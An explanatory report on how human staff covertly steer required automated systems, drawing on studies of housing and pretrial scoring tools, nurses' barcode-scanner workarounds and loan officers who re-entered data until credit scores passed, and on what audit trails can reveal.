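# How human overseers steer the AI systems they are required to use

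## Overseers, required systems and the ways of steering them

Many hospitals, banks and public agencies require their staff to use an automated system and rely on them to check its results. Suppose a city housing office does this. An official interviews a man who has lost his flat, enters his answers into a scoring tool and gets 58. Applicants who score 60 or more go on the priority list. The man said he had slept outdoors for about ten nights in the past month. The official thinks he belongs on the list, so she changes the ten to twenty, runs the tool again, gets 63 and files that result. The file contains a single signed form with one score, and nothing about it looks unusual.

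The official is an *overseer*, a person who must use an automated system and check its results. The tool is a *required system*, one that staff must use, whether it works by fixed rules, statistics or a language model. The housing office is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the system to use and is responsible for how it operates. The city is the *principal*, the body on whose behalf the official acts. A *run* is one submission of answers and the score it returns. The *cut-off* is the score at which the outcome changes, here 60. The official was *steering* the tool, which means covertly influencing a required system so that it returns an outcome the overseer already prefers.

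Most field evidence on steering comes from paper forms, fixed rules and points-based scores. It shows how people behave when they are required to use a tool, but applying it to newer AI requires care.

### Override, correction and acceptance

The official had an open route to the same end. She could have left the 58 standing and written that she was putting the man on the list anyway, with her reasons. That is an *override*, an open and recorded decision to depart from the system's result. Some deployers provide for it. In Virginia, pretrial officers fill in a points-based tool that produces a recommendation to release or detain a defendant before trial, and they may depart from the recommendation if they justify it to the court in writing. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, drew on interviews with 74 people in and around such agencies across the United States. State guidelines in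 Virginia tell officers to override no more than 15 percent of recommendations, Riley reports, and officers can get round the limit by putting their misgivings in a written explanation without filing a formal override. (Riley's own use of the word is wider, and takes in interventions that leave no trace.)

An honest correction is harder to tell from steering, because the keystrokes can be identical. If the man had said twenty nights and the official had typed ten by mistake, she would have changed the same box, run the tool again and filed the same 63. The difference is whether she believed the new answer. An official who enters an answer she believes is false is still steering, even if she thinks the old score was unfair and the new one is right.

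Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, finds the same difficulty in software that sorts cases into classes. People change inputs to get the output they want, some to force a mistake and others to undo one. Where nobody knows the true answer for the individual case, nobody can tell the two apart from the data alone. This matters less for a date of birth, which someone can look up, than for a judgement such as "in urgent need".

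Overseers can also fail in the opposite way, by accepting the output passively. An overseer who has good reason to doubt the 58, but files it because the tool produced it, has not influenced or checked the result. Psychologists call this automation bias, which *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* defines as overreliance on algorithmic advice even when other sources give warning signals. Earlier research mostly attributed it to the limits of human attention and reasoning. *How context matters* (2025), a study of welfare staff who supervise automated decisions, looks instead at the setting: policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology itself.

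### Where an overseer can steer

The easiest way to steer a required system is to confirm a check that nobody made. Many systems will not proceed until the user declares a step complete, and they receive no other evidence that it was done. In *Theory of Workarounds*, a review of several hundred articles on how people get round systems at work, Alter (2014) cites social workers at a children's service who faced production targets. They logged some cases as completed while still holding them for further review, so anyone reading the log would have thought the targets had been met.

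Officials can change the inputs to a system, as the housing official did, even when no computer is involved. Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, describes how the Washington, D.C. police took pride in a fall in serious crime until a study showed that officers were valuing the goods taken in most burglaries at under fifty dollars, the level above which a burglary counted as serious. If a question is loose enough, an overseer may not need to enter anything false. Virginia's tool includes a question about whether the defendant has a job. One officer told Riley that the threshold was 20 hours of work a week, while a colleague in the same agency put it at 30 and did not count odd jobs. Riley presents this as inconsistency, not manipulation, but an officer who wanted a particular score could choose the reading that produced it.

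Steering a system is much easier when overseers can run it repeatedly, because they can see which answers change the result. A pretrial officer told Riley that when a defendant is close to the line between a recommendation for and against release, the officer changes the answers on employment and drug history "to see where it falls". Usually the outcome stays the same. In a few cases it flips, and the officer then decides whether the better result is legitimate. At one bank, loan officers re-entered data until the score passed. If four answers on a form each have two defensible readings, there are sixteen ways to complete it, and the overseer needs only one that clears the cut-off. The filed run then reflects the most convenient reading of the case, which may not be the most likely one.

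An overseer can also keep the entries truthful but change the facts behind them, so an auditor who compares the two will find that they match. In another of Lipsky's examples, New York sanitation workers watered their garbage so that trucks with unfinished rounds would reach the expected weight at the landfill. Alter cites hospitals that lowered their own death rates by transferring dying patients elsewhere.

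In selective reliance, the overseer leaves the system's result unchanged but cites the score when it agrees with her and finds grounds to discount it when it does not. She may not do this deliberately. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* tests a related habit called selective adherence, which means adopting algorithmic advice when it matches a stereotype. In one experiment, participants leaned towards following a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, about equally whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. A replication with 1,345 civil servants did not find the pattern. The researchers ran it shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, and they suspect that the scandal had put officials on their guard. Detecting selective reliance requires comparing many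 files.

Finally, someone with enough authority can change the system's rules by moving the cut-off, reweighting a question or redefining a category. Every later run then appears to follow the rules. The opportunity is often mundane. The Public Safety Assessment, another American pretrial tool, counts prior violent convictions, but its categories do not exactly match local criminal codes, so some person or office has to decide which offences are violent. Riley found that counties within one state interpreted the same risk factors differently, but she does not allege that anyone chose an interpretation to get a particular result. Someone who did so would change the scores of a whole class of defendants without altering any individual form.

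### Why staff do it

Lipsky studies *street-level bureaucrats*, the teachers, police officers, welfare workers and judges who deal directly with the public and have wide discretion over what people get. His central claim is that these workers' decisions and routines effectively become the policy, whatever the legislature wrote. Rules do not remove this discretion, mainly because the situations are too complicated to reduce to set procedures and because society wants officials to respond to the person in front of them as well as to be impartial. Managers want results that fit the agency's goals, while workers want to get through the caseload in a way they can defend to themselves. Managers also depend on these workers, which limits how hard they can press them.

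The Veterans Administration (VA), which runs hospitals for US veterans, barred those hospitals from treating outpatients, except people who needed tests before an expected admission. Doctors seem to have used this "pre-bedcare" category for patients they had no plan to admit. Lipsky infers this from what happened once the VA allowed outpatient care openly. At one hospital, the new programme took 148 patients in its first five months, the pre-bedcare list fell from 122 to 73, and 51 patients moved directly from that list to the new programme. The evidence is indirect, but those transfers are hard to explain if the patients had really been waiting for beds.

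Getting around a rule to help some clients can harm others, as Lipsky's Boston case shows, although he has some sympathy with reading the doctors' story as one of good doctors beating a bad rule. In 1968 the city's housing authority, under federal pressure to racially integrate its projects, adopted a rule that offered applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Many staff wanted to go on serving their traditional clients, above all elderly poor white tenants. They told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies and processed the rest routinely. They also found the files they wanted among the disorganised records, while others stayed lost. Other applicants had to wait as a result.

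Agency theory, a body of economic thought, studies how a principal can arrange matters so that an agent serves the principal's goals. Alter's theory describes how the agent, in this case the worker, decides whether to comply or use a *workaround*, an informal practice that gets past an obstacle in a system, for good or bad reasons. Workarounds arise, according to Alter, when something blocks the worker's preferred way of working, when her goals diverge from the principal's, or both. The worker sees a need, thinks of possible workarounds and weighs their benefits, drawbacks and risks. Her knowledge of the system limits her options. Monitoring affects her chance of getting caught, rewards affect what she stands to gain, and ethics may rule some options out. She then picks one option or none, and her choice may affect people elsewhere who rely on the data.

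The housing official's case fits the theory closely. She has a sympathetic applicant, a score two points short, a fair idea of which question counts, and no reason to think that anyone compares runs. But the theory fits so many cases partly because Alter revised it until it did. He acknowledges that many of his sources lacked the detail to confirm every step, and that his search found no accounts of workarounds that people considered and then dropped. The theory describes well how steering happens, but not how often people resist the temptation.

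Studies of workarounds cannot supply that figure either, because a workaround does not always steer the system. For example, a clerk who keeps a private spreadsheet because the official database is slow is working around the database without steering it. In *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2013) reviewed 58 studies and found that only 17 defined the term. In *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019) concluded that researchers have not always applied the word to the same phenomenon.

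Motives vary, and some are respectable. Saving time is probably the most ordinary. Alter mentions call-centre staff in insurance who type dummy data into required fields because the software will not quote a price until the form is full. Another motive is money. In two New England states in the 1980s, the share of strokes given the more severe and better-paid of two diagnoses rose from 28 to 72 percent after payment came to depend on the diagnosis. More careful coding may explain some of that rise, but the rise seems too large for that to be the only cause.

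Fear of blame can lead staff to depart from a tool's recommendation openly as well as covertly. A pretrial officer told Riley that in rape cases he recommends against release whatever the tool's result, so that a judge who disagrees has to override him and take the responsibility. One agency prints a disclaimer on every report that the recommendation is automatic and reflects nobody's opinion. Lipsky saw the same response to blame in staff who deny having any discretion and say "It's the law".

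Professional judgement is the hardest motive to dismiss. Slee cites the legal scholar Jennifer Raso's research on welfare caseworkers in Ontario, whose agency had replaced much of their judgement with a rule-based scoring system. The caseworkers learned to enter client data in ways that brought the decisions closer to their own reading of clients' needs and of welfare law. If their reading of the law was right, they were serving the principal better than the tool did, but nobody else could check whether it was right.

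### What a reviewer could tell from the record

An *audit trail* is the stored record that lets a later reviewer reconstruct how someone reached a decision. Applicants who appeal, managers who suspect a false entry and the people who maintain the tool all need it. If the housing tool does underrate people who sleep outdoors, the 58 that the official discarded was evidence of the fault, and an override would have preserved it.

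The question in every case is whether a reviewer could tell from the record what happened. For the housing official, that depends on what the software stores. If it keeps only the filed form, the reviewer cannot tell. If it keeps both runs, the changed answer, the time and the user's name, she can see that the official changed ten to twenty just after a score fell short. She still cannot tell whether that was steering or a correction unless the software also asked for a reason and the official gave an honest one.

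Writing in 1980, Lipsky was pessimistic about records of this kind. He observed that front-line staff write them sketchily and defensively, with later scrutiny in mind. A record can help show that a worker followed the procedure, but not that the action suited the case. Software can now log every run without anyone's cooperation, which fixes the sketchiness but not the defensive writing.

Riley offers four tests of an officer's behaviour. *Formality* is how far rules or conventions govern the behaviour. *Traceability* is whether a record of it leads back to a particular officer. *Observability* is who sees it, and *enforceability* is whether it breaks an explicit rule. A written override in Virginia is formal and traceable, and the judge sees it. The housing official's second run is informal, no one else saw it, and it is traceable only if the software kept the first run. It would break any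 rule against false entries, but the office could enforce such a rule only if it discovered the second run.

Even a complete log covers only what passes through the system. The reviewer needs an outside source to catch a change in the underlying facts or a check that someone confirmed doing but never did. Such sources include a night shelter's register or the applicant's own account of what he told the official.

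## Nurses and hospital barcode scanners

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence of staff confirming checks that they never made. Many require nurses to scan barcodes before giving a drug. The system compares the codes with an order, which is a simple automated check that involves no AI or prediction. Nurses must use it, but they remain responsible for reading the label and recognising the patient themselves.

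The nurse scans her badge to log in. She fetches the drug, compares its label with the patient's medication record on the screen, and scans the barcode on the package. Then she scans the barcode on the patient's wristband. The software looks up the patient's orders and checks what nurses call the five rights: patient, drug, dose, route and time. If everything matches, she gives the drug and records it. If something doesn't match, the software shows or sounds an alert. She can correct the mistake, for instance by fetching the right drug, or override the alert and enter a reason. A central database stores every alert, override and dose.

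Lichtner and Dowding explain in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration* that the barcode system can prevent an error only if the nurse completes the scans before giving the drug, one patient at a time. If she scans for two patients and then carries both sets of drugs down the corridor, she can still mix them up. The wristband scan is the only step that links the electronic record to the person in the bed.

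### Fifteen workarounds and their causes

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied how nurses used barcode scanners between 2003 and 2006 at an academic hospital in the American Midwest and four hospitals in one East Coast group (*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, 2008). They carried out 62 structured observations of drug rounds, shadowed nurses, interviewed 29 of them, and sat in on staff meetings. At the Midwestern hospital, they joined a team that listed 202 ways giving a drug could go wrong, 92 of which involved the barcode system. They also analysed a month of override logs from the East Coast hospitals.

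The researchers found 15 types of workaround. Seven leave out a step, such as scanning the patient. One reverses the order of steps, with the nurse recording a dose before the patient has swallowed it. The other seven alter a step or add one. For example, a nurse who needs four tablets scans one packet four times, even though another packet may hold a different strength. Another nurse mutes the alarm to avoid disturbing patients. They linked these practices to 31 probable causes, including faulty equipment, hospital policies, patients' behaviour and the layout of the building. Most workarounds had several causes.

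In the logs for December 2005, nurses overrode the drug check in 31,772 of 307,698 administrations (10.3 percent) and the patient check in 6,035 of 142,203 cases (4.2 percent). These figures count only the occasions when a nurse went ahead without a confirming scan and left a reason in the system, so they exclude workarounds that did not trigger an override. In 24,620 of the drug overrides, more than three quarters, the nurse reported only that the barcode would not scan, without specifying whether the barcode, the scanner or something else was at fault.

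### A wristband kept away from the patient

Suppose a patient, Mr Ahmed, is due a blood-pressure tablet at ten in the evening. He is asleep with his wrist under the blankets, and the computer cart does not fit through his door. The nurse has looked after him all week and keeps a copy of his wristband on her belt. She scans the tablet and the copy in the corridor. The drug, dose and time match Mr Ahmed's order, so the software gives no alert. She then takes the tablet in to him.

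The log now contains her name, his name, the drug, the dose, the time and two successful scans, just as it would if she had scanned the band on his wrist. It doesn't show where the copy was or who swallowed the tablet. If she had walked into the wrong room and given the tablet to the patient next door, the log would still show a correctly checked dose for Mr Ahmed. A doctor trying to work out why the other patient had fainted would find no sign that they had taken anything.

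Koppel and colleagues found copies like this on carts, doorjambs, clipboards and scanners, and on nurses' sleeves, worn like bangles. They learned about the copies from observation, interviews, meetings and the team's list of possible failures. They had used the override logs to help identify skipped scans, but do not list the logs as a source for this practice.

This is *false confirmation*, in which the overseer supplies the input that is supposed to prove a check was made, without making the check. The nurse steers the system by covertly arranging a match that lets her proceed. Unlike the housing official, she is not trying to change what the patient receives. She may be quite sure who he is, and she will usually be right, but the wristband scan is meant to catch the rare cases when she is wrong. Scanning a copy of the wristband removes that protection.

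The same thing can happen with the drug. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021), a column on hospital safety, describes a nurse who faced a smudged label and copied the medication label from the hospital's ordering system instead. The system was then comparing the order with a copy of the order, so the two were bound to match. Hospitals often require a second nurse to confirm high-risk drugs, but Koppel and colleagues found that some confirmed without looking at the drug. The log then contains two nurses' names even though at most one of them checked.

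Some workarounds put false information into the record. A nurse may scan a syringe holding 10 mg of morphine, give the 4 mg the doctor ordered, and leave the dose recorded as 10 mg because correcting it takes extra steps. Other items among the 15, such as a doctor never opening the medication record, are not examples of steering.

If the nurse had left Mr Ahmed's wristband unscanned, the software would have asked for a reason and stored an override under her name. Scanning a copy of the wristband was quicker and looked like perfect compliance. Targets can strengthen the incentive to scan a copy, because the copy counts as a successful scan. *Efforts Used to Increase Nursing Barcode Scan Rates on a Burn Unit* (Thielges, Rogers and Thibodeau, 2025) describes a project that aimed for every nurse to scan both the wristband and the drug label at least 95 percent of the time.

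Most dose records are probably accurate. *Electronic medication records show accuracy gaps* reports on a 2026 randomised trial by Badgery-Parker and colleagues, in which staff documented most doses correctly. But some recorded details did not match what observers saw, and some recorded times were earlier than the time the nurse gave the drug.

### Workarounds and medication errors

The wristband scan appears to catch mistakes. In *Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications*, Man, Blandford and colleagues (2025) examined a month of alerts from four wards in a London hospital trust. Staff changed what they were doing after 93 of 114 warnings that they had scanned the wrong patient's wristband. They did so after only 37 percent of all 586 alerts, partly because some alerts do not indicate an error. For example, two 2.5 mg tablets can trigger a warning even though they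 add up to the 5 mg the doctor ordered.

*Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018) measured both workarounds and errors in 5,793 administrations to 1,230 patients at four Dutch hospitals. Three trained pharmacy students accompanied 272 nurses on their rounds between 2014 and 2016. The nurses knew they were being observed, but not exactly what the observer was recording. After each round, the students compared their notes with the ward's procedures.

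The 2018 analysis of errors found at least one workaround in 66 percent of administrations. A follow-up, *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020), examined what made workarounds more likely. It reports workarounds in 3,633 of the same 5,793 administrations, or 62.7 percent, and does not explain the difference. Of those 3,633, 36 percent involved a procedural workaround such as not scanning at all, 28 percent a problem with scanning the patient, often a missing wristband, and 11 percent a problem with scanning the drug. The categories do not separate false confirmations from steps that nurses skipped, so neither the 66 nor the 62.7 percent figure measures how often nurses steered the system.

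Errors were more common when there was a workaround. After adjusting for other factors, van der Veen and colleagues estimated that the odds of an error were 3.06 times as high with a workaround as without one (95 percent confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so if, for example, one in ten administrations without a workaround contained an error, about one in four with a workaround would.

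The correlation between workarounds and errors does not prove that the workarounds caused the errors, because nobody randomly assigned nurses to follow the procedure or depart from it. A nurse with too many patients may skip scans and miss doses because she is short of time, and forcing her to scan would not give her more. A confusing order might also lead a nurse to depart from the procedure and make a mistake. Statistical adjustment accounts only for differences that researchers have measured.

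The kinds of error are another reason for caution. Omitted doses made up 78 percent of the common errors the study recorded, while drugs nobody had ordered made up 8 percent and wrong doses 6 percent. Scanning a wristband mainly protects against giving a drug to the wrong person. Skipping the system could plausibly lead to missed doses, since AHRQ PSNet, the patient-safety website of a US government health agency, lists omissions among the errors that barcode systems reduce. But being rushed could equally cause a nurse both to skip the system and to miss doses.

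Roberts's *Nurses’ Medication Administration Workarounds* examines incident reports involving workarounds. The most common actual or potential consequence was an extra dose, in 86 reports, compared with 14 for a missed dose. About 70 percent of the consequences reached the patient. But staff are more likely to report a workaround that went wrong, so these reports cannot show how many end harmlessly.

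### How far bad design explains it

A common defence of nurses is that they work around bad design rather than safety. On this view, in the terms of Alter's theory, they face an obstacle but share the hospital's goals.

Koppel and colleagues judged that none of the workarounds they identified was malicious. Staff were working around wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked, dead batteries, and carts too large for the rooms. Some labels reminding staff to scan the barcode covered it. Scanning a wristband could also mean waking a sick patient. Similar faults have persisted. In *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing*, a 2026 focus group study, hospital pharmacists described products with several codes, only some of which worked. Staff without time to try each one might bypass the scanner.

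Kuitunen, Laakkonen and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, reviewed 11 qualitative studies from six countries. All 11 found barriers to using the technology as intended, and eight described workarounds in response. The review is not fully independent, because it includes the study by Koppel and colleagues and most of the other studies present the nurses' point of view. People explaining why they broke a rule have some reason to blame the equipment. The review attributes risky behaviour to both system problems and individual choices.

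The Dutch follow-up found no clear link between the share of drugs with barcodes and nurses' use of workarounds. If faulty barcodes were the main cause, workarounds should be less common where more of the drugs have barcodes. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.22 for hospitals where less than 99 percent of the drugs had barcodes, compared with those at or above that level. The confidence interval ran from 0.47 to 3.15, so a substantial effect in either direction remains possible. Nurses' experience made no clear difference either.

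Workload was much more strongly associated with workarounds. Nurses used a workaround in 45 percent of administrations with up to five patients per nurse, and in 85 percent with six or more. The share rose from 54 percent in the early morning round to 94 percent in the evening round. Both differences remained after adjustment, with odds ratios of 5.61 for the higher patient load and 3.60 for the evening.

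Barcodes are no harder to read in the evening, so design alone cannot explain that pattern. But a slow scanner takes up more of a nurse's time when she has more patients, so bad design and understaffing can reinforce each other. The study cannot completely separate their effects, because two of its four hospitals had higher average patient loads than the other two, and each hospital used different software.

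The London study avoids the second problem, because all its wards used the same record system. Man and colleagues analysed 613,868 administrations on five wards over 16 months. Nurses scanned the patient's wristband for 4.6 percent of administrations on the busiest ward, an acute medical unit, and for 89 percent on a urology ward that took mainly planned admissions. Workload probably explains much of that gap, but it does not explain the difference between two neurology and neurosurgery wards that gave similar numbers of doses each day. Nurses scanned 7 percent of drugs on one and 44 percent on the other.

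The ward with the higher rate had a campaign, led by a senior nurse, that recognised the staff who scanned most and encouraged them to report problems with the equipment. Wristband scanning there rose from about 30 to 75 percent over the study, while scanning declined on the other four wards. A study summarised by AHRQ PSNet found similar barriers on wards with high and low scanner use, and attributed an important part of the difference in use to team culture and accountability. Bad design gives nurses good reasons to work around the scanner, but how often they do so also depends on staffing and on what their ward expects, so redesign alone may not end the practice.

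Nurses' recorded reasons also do not establish how much design is to blame. The London software required nurses to choose a reason from a menu before continuing without a scan. Over time, "barcode unreadable", the first item on the menu, became the most common choice for drugs. On busy wards, observers saw nurses bypass the prompt without trying to scan. Some barcodes were certainly unreadable, but the log cannot show which ones.

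## Loan officers who re-entered data until the score passed

Nurses who scan a copied wristband usually still mean to give the patient the right drug, but loan officers at a major European bank changed the outcome by re-entering data. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) covers consumer loans the bank handled between May 2008 and June 2010. A statistical credit score determined whether an application could go ahead. Officers could not override a rejection, but they could change what they had entered and run the score again. The 242,011 applications in the study were scored 442,255 times, an average of 1.83 times each, and one was scored 69 times.

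### The score and the bonus

The bank rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) by combining five scores. One came from an outside credit agency. The other four were based on demographic details such as age and sex, activity in any account the applicant held with the bank, her record on any loan she already had there, and her finances. For the financial score, the officer typed in her income, costs, assets and debts.

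Until the end of 2008, the software rejected anyone with a rating worse than 14. On 1 January 2009 the bank, worried about the financial crisis, moved the cut-off to 11.

Officers could earn a bonus of up to 25 percent of their fixed salary, based on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid. They received a fee for each completed loan, which was slightly higher if the customer had a better rating. The average fee was about 20 times what an officer gained from improving a rating by one notch, so officers benefited most from getting the customer past the cut-off. The bank also ranked its officers against each other at least once a week. When it tightened the cut-off, it left their targets unchanged, although fewer customers could pass.

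Officers who entered false data risked being caught, because they had to file documents such as a salary certificate with each loan, and risk managers later checked a random sample. But nobody checked individual loans before the bank granted them.

### Five runs in thirteen minutes

On 4 May 2009, an officer entered an application for a loan of 4,000 euros. The officer changed the customer's income and debts but kept the assets and costs the same throughout.

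| Time | Monthly income (euros) | Debts (euros) | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03:24 pm | 1,900 | 23,000 | 12 | Software rejects |
| 4:14:28 pm | 1,950 | 23,000 | 12 | Software rejects |
| 4:15:00 pm | 1,950 | 10,000 | 11 | Officer rejects |
| 4:15:31 pm | 1,950 | 19,000 | 12 | Software rejects |
| 4:16:23 pm | 1,950 | 10,000 | 11 | Loan accepted |

The customer first missed the cut-off by one notch. The loan officer added 50 euros to her income, which made no difference, and then removed 13,000 euros of debt, which produced a passing score. The officer then rejected the application by hand and raised the debts to 19,000 euros, which brought back the failing score. Fifty-two seconds later, the debts were 10,000 euros again and the loan was approved.

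Berg and colleagues consider this case particularly striking because the final 10,000 clearly does not correct an earlier mistake. If the officer had believed that figure, she would have had no reason to replace it with 19,000. The log does not contain the customer's true debts, so she could conceivably have made an honest mistake, but the sequence of entries makes that hard to believe. She may have tried 19,000 to see whether a smaller change would be enough.

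### Manipulation or honest correction

Few applications are this clear. An officer whose customer fails has good reason to look for typing mistakes. Berg and colleagues therefore looked across all the applications for patterns that honest correction would not produce.

Before 2009, officers ran applications that just passed on the first try, with a score of 14, an average of 2.09 times, and those that just failed, with a score of 15, an average of 3.23 times. After the bank moved the cut-off, the jump came between 11 (1.93 runs) and 12 (2.76 runs). With other differences between applications held constant, failing the first run was associated with roughly 30 percent more runs. This shows that officers reacted to rejection, but not that they were dishonest, since a careful officer might also recheck a form that failed and leave alone one that passed.

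The cut-off moved, so a customer who first scored 12 passed in 2008 but failed in 2009. The average number of runs for such customers rose from 1.93 to 2.76, while it hardly changed for customers with ratings from 1 to 10. The extra runs were therefore not caused by untidy finances among customers rated 12, or by officers rechecking everyone because of the crisis.

Customers who first scored 15 had been one notch short of passing and were now four notches short. Their average number of runs fell from 3.23 to 2.73. Officers may have put less effort into cases that were out of reach. But even customers with the worst possible rating, 24, whom an officer could hardly have expected to get to 11, averaged 2.40 runs in the later period. Some of the repeated runs were probably honest checks, or attempts to see what the software would do.

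The inputs that changed were the ones officers controlled. Among applications that failed the first run, the financial score improved by an average of 0.188 points between the first and last runs, compared with 0.029 among those that passed. The other four scores barely moved. About 16 percent of the applications that failed at first, or roughly 5,600, had passed by the last run. However, officers also make honest mistakes when typing in these figures, so this test cannot distinguish manipulation from the correction of mistakes either.

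Later defaults are the best evidence of whether officers were correcting mistakes. If they were, the final entries should have been accurate, and loans that took many runs should have defaulted no more often than others with the same rating. When the cut-off was 14, 12.15 percent of loans rated 14 that took more than two runs defaulted within a year, compared with 7.09 percent of those that took one or two. After the cut-off moved to 11, the figures for loans rated 11 were 10.11 and 7.83 percent. No other rating showed a clear difference, and neither did 11 while the cut-off was still 14. Many runs were associated with more defaults only at the cut-off, where re-entering data could have turned a rejection into an approval.

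Part of this gap may have an innocent explanation. Each rating covers a range of risk, and a customer who has just moved from 15 to 14 is probably at the riskier end of 14, even if every entry is true. This is unlikely to explain the 12.15 percent default rate in the earlier period, because loans that took one or two runs defaulted at similar rates whether they were rated 13 (7.76 percent) or 14 (7.09 percent). The explanation is more plausible for the later period, because default rates doubled between ratings 10 and 11 and the gap was smaller.

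Another result is evidence against honest correction in both periods. The customer's first rating predicted default, but the improvement between the first and last runs did not. If officers had been replacing wrong figures with right ones, the improvement should have helped predict who would repay.

Loans defaulted more often when officers had reduced the customer's recorded debts or living costs, but not when they had added income or assets. Berg and colleagues suggest that this is because officers need documents to support a higher income but can simply leave out a debt.

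They also expected an officer who was checking facts to take longer than one who was trying out numbers. Among loans with more than one run, those with shorter gaps between runs did default more often, but the difference was small. They estimated that a gap of a minute instead of an hour was associated with a default rate about 0.3 percentage points higher. A short gap is also weak evidence about any single loan, since correcting a genuine typing mistake takes seconds.

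Together, these tests are strong evidence that officers manipulated data near the cut-off, but they do not show which officers did so or which loans were affected. Even in the worst group, nearly 88 percent of loans had not defaulted after a year, so whether a loan defaulted does not reliably show whether its data were false.

A memo from another bank shows the intention more directly. In 2008 a JPMorgan Chase employee sent mortgage brokers a document called "Zippy Cheats & Tricks", named after the bank's automated system for assessing mortgages. If an application still failed, the memo advised raising the income by $500 "to see if you can get the findings you want" and doing the same for assets, according to HousingWire's *It's always the weakest link*. The bank fired the employee, who said a colleague had sent her the memo. According to CBS News' *Zippy*, the bank said, "This is not how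 we do things." The memo describes the same method of trial and error, but it doesn't show how many people followed the advice.

### The runs missing from the official record

The European bank's official systems kept only the last run for each application and deleted the other 200,244 runs, or 45 percent of the total. For the 4,000-euro loan, a reviewer would have seen a single run with debts of 10,000 euros and a rating of 11, which looked like an ordinary customer who had just passed.

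A single risk-management database recorded every run. Loan officers generally did not know this, and the risk managers had rarely used the database. Berg and colleagues needed it to count runs, compare first and last entries, and measure the time between them.

The deletions also skewed the totals available to managers. In the official data, 13 percent of applications fell short of the cut-off, compared with 20 percent across all runs. Random checks of the documents could not make up for the missing runs. They might catch an officer who had overstated a customer's income, because the salary certificate was in the file, but they might miss a debt the officer had left out, because the file might contain no record of it.

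False entries may also have affected other customers. The bank calibrated its ratings against past defaults and used them to set interest rates. If it used the filed entries in that calibration, omitted debts would have made a rating of 11 look riskier than it was for customers whose details were true, and those customers could have paid higher rates.

Keeping every run would not catch every false entry, because an officer who knows the scoring well can enter a false figure that passes the first time. Berg and colleagues looked for an unusual cluster of first ratings just on the passing side of the cut-off and found none. They had expected this, since officers did not know that anyone was recording their first attempts. But loans from officers who had recently done many runs defaulted more often. The researchers suspect that experienced officers were better at manipulating the score and needed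 fewer attempts. If officers had known about the database, more of them might have worked out the figures before the first run.

Some organisations look at repeated runs. Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from American lenders, gives them an automated system called Desktop Underwriter. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-11, DU Underwriting Findings Report* (2022) describes a message that alerts lenders when an unusually high number of resubmissions may result from data manipulation. Its *Desktop Underwriter Potential Red Flag Messages* (2026) lists another warning, which appears when someone changes a home from an investment property to the borrower's main residence on a later run. The lender should then confirm that the earlier entry was a mistake, get a detailed explanation or change the home back to an investment property.

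These warnings do not affect the system's recommendation, and they go to the lender, whose own staff may have made the changes. In September 2026, Fannie Mae (2026) moved the message about repeated submissions from the "potential red flag" section of its report to a section for observations.

### How far the bonus explains it

The most obvious explanation for the extra runs is that officers' pay depended on how much they lent. When the cut-off score changed, the extra runs shifted with it, and the cut-off determined whether an officer earned a fee. Officers also did more runs for larger loans, which earned them more. But every officer in the study worked under the same bonus scheme, so the data cannot show what they would have done on a fixed salary. Some may have felt sorry for their customers, or feared a low place in the weekly ranking more than they wanted the money.

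In the working paper, officers who had recently completed a smaller share of their applications tended to do more scoring runs. That link disappears when the researchers compare each officer with herself at other times, which suggests it reflects lasting differences between officers more than the effect of a few bad months.

The published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), adds a pattern that points more clearly to the bonus as a motive. Manipulation was widespread, and low-performing officers manipulated more towards the end of the year. The bonus depended on lending over a year, so officers who were behind would have had the strongest reason to push loans through at that point. Sympathy for customers would not obviously increase at the end of the year, although pressure from managers might.

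The published paper also estimates that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity, its annual profit as a share of the money its owners have invested, by 1.5 percentage points. A bank earning 10 percent, for example, would earn 8.5 percent instead. The bank had excluded its officers' judgement from lending decisions but still relied on them for the data.

Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied a more direct test of volume pay, an experiment in which another bank began paying some of its loan officers by the volume of loans they originated. Those officers made 31 percent more new loans, and the average loan was 15 percent larger. The default rate rose by 24 percent, although the approved loans looked no riskier on paper.

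This is good evidence that paying loan officers by volume can lead to worse lending. It is weaker evidence that such pay leads to steering, because the officers may have made worse decisions without falsifying anything. Agarwal and Ben-David found that the officers gave more weight to figures such as credit scores when approving loans. They may have given less weight to what else they knew about the customer.

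### Ratings that a second reviewer may cut

A bank that distrusts its officers' entries can ask a second person to approve them. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, examined how officers at six Swiss retail banks responded to this check. They analysed 10,568 credit ratings that 580 loan officers gave to 3,661 small businesses between 2006 and 2013. All six banks used the same statistical tool, which rated businesses from 1 (worst) to 8 (best).

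The tool combined a score from the firm's accounts and repayment history with the loan officer's answers to seven questions on matters such as the quality of the firm's management. She answered each on a scale from below average to above average. She could then openly override the result by filing a report with her reasons. More than three quarters of the ratings needed approval from a credit officer, who could change them. Loan officers' pay and promotion depended partly on how much they lent, but credit officers' did not. The banks' rules set in advance which ratings needed approval, so loan officers knew when to expect a review.

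To measure the officer's influence, Brown and colleagues compared the rating she proposed with a baseline, the rating the client would have received if she had answered "average" to every question and made no override. Ratings that needed approval exceeded this baseline by about 0.2 notches more than similar ratings that did not, so roughly one in five reviewed ratings was a notch higher than it would have been without a review.

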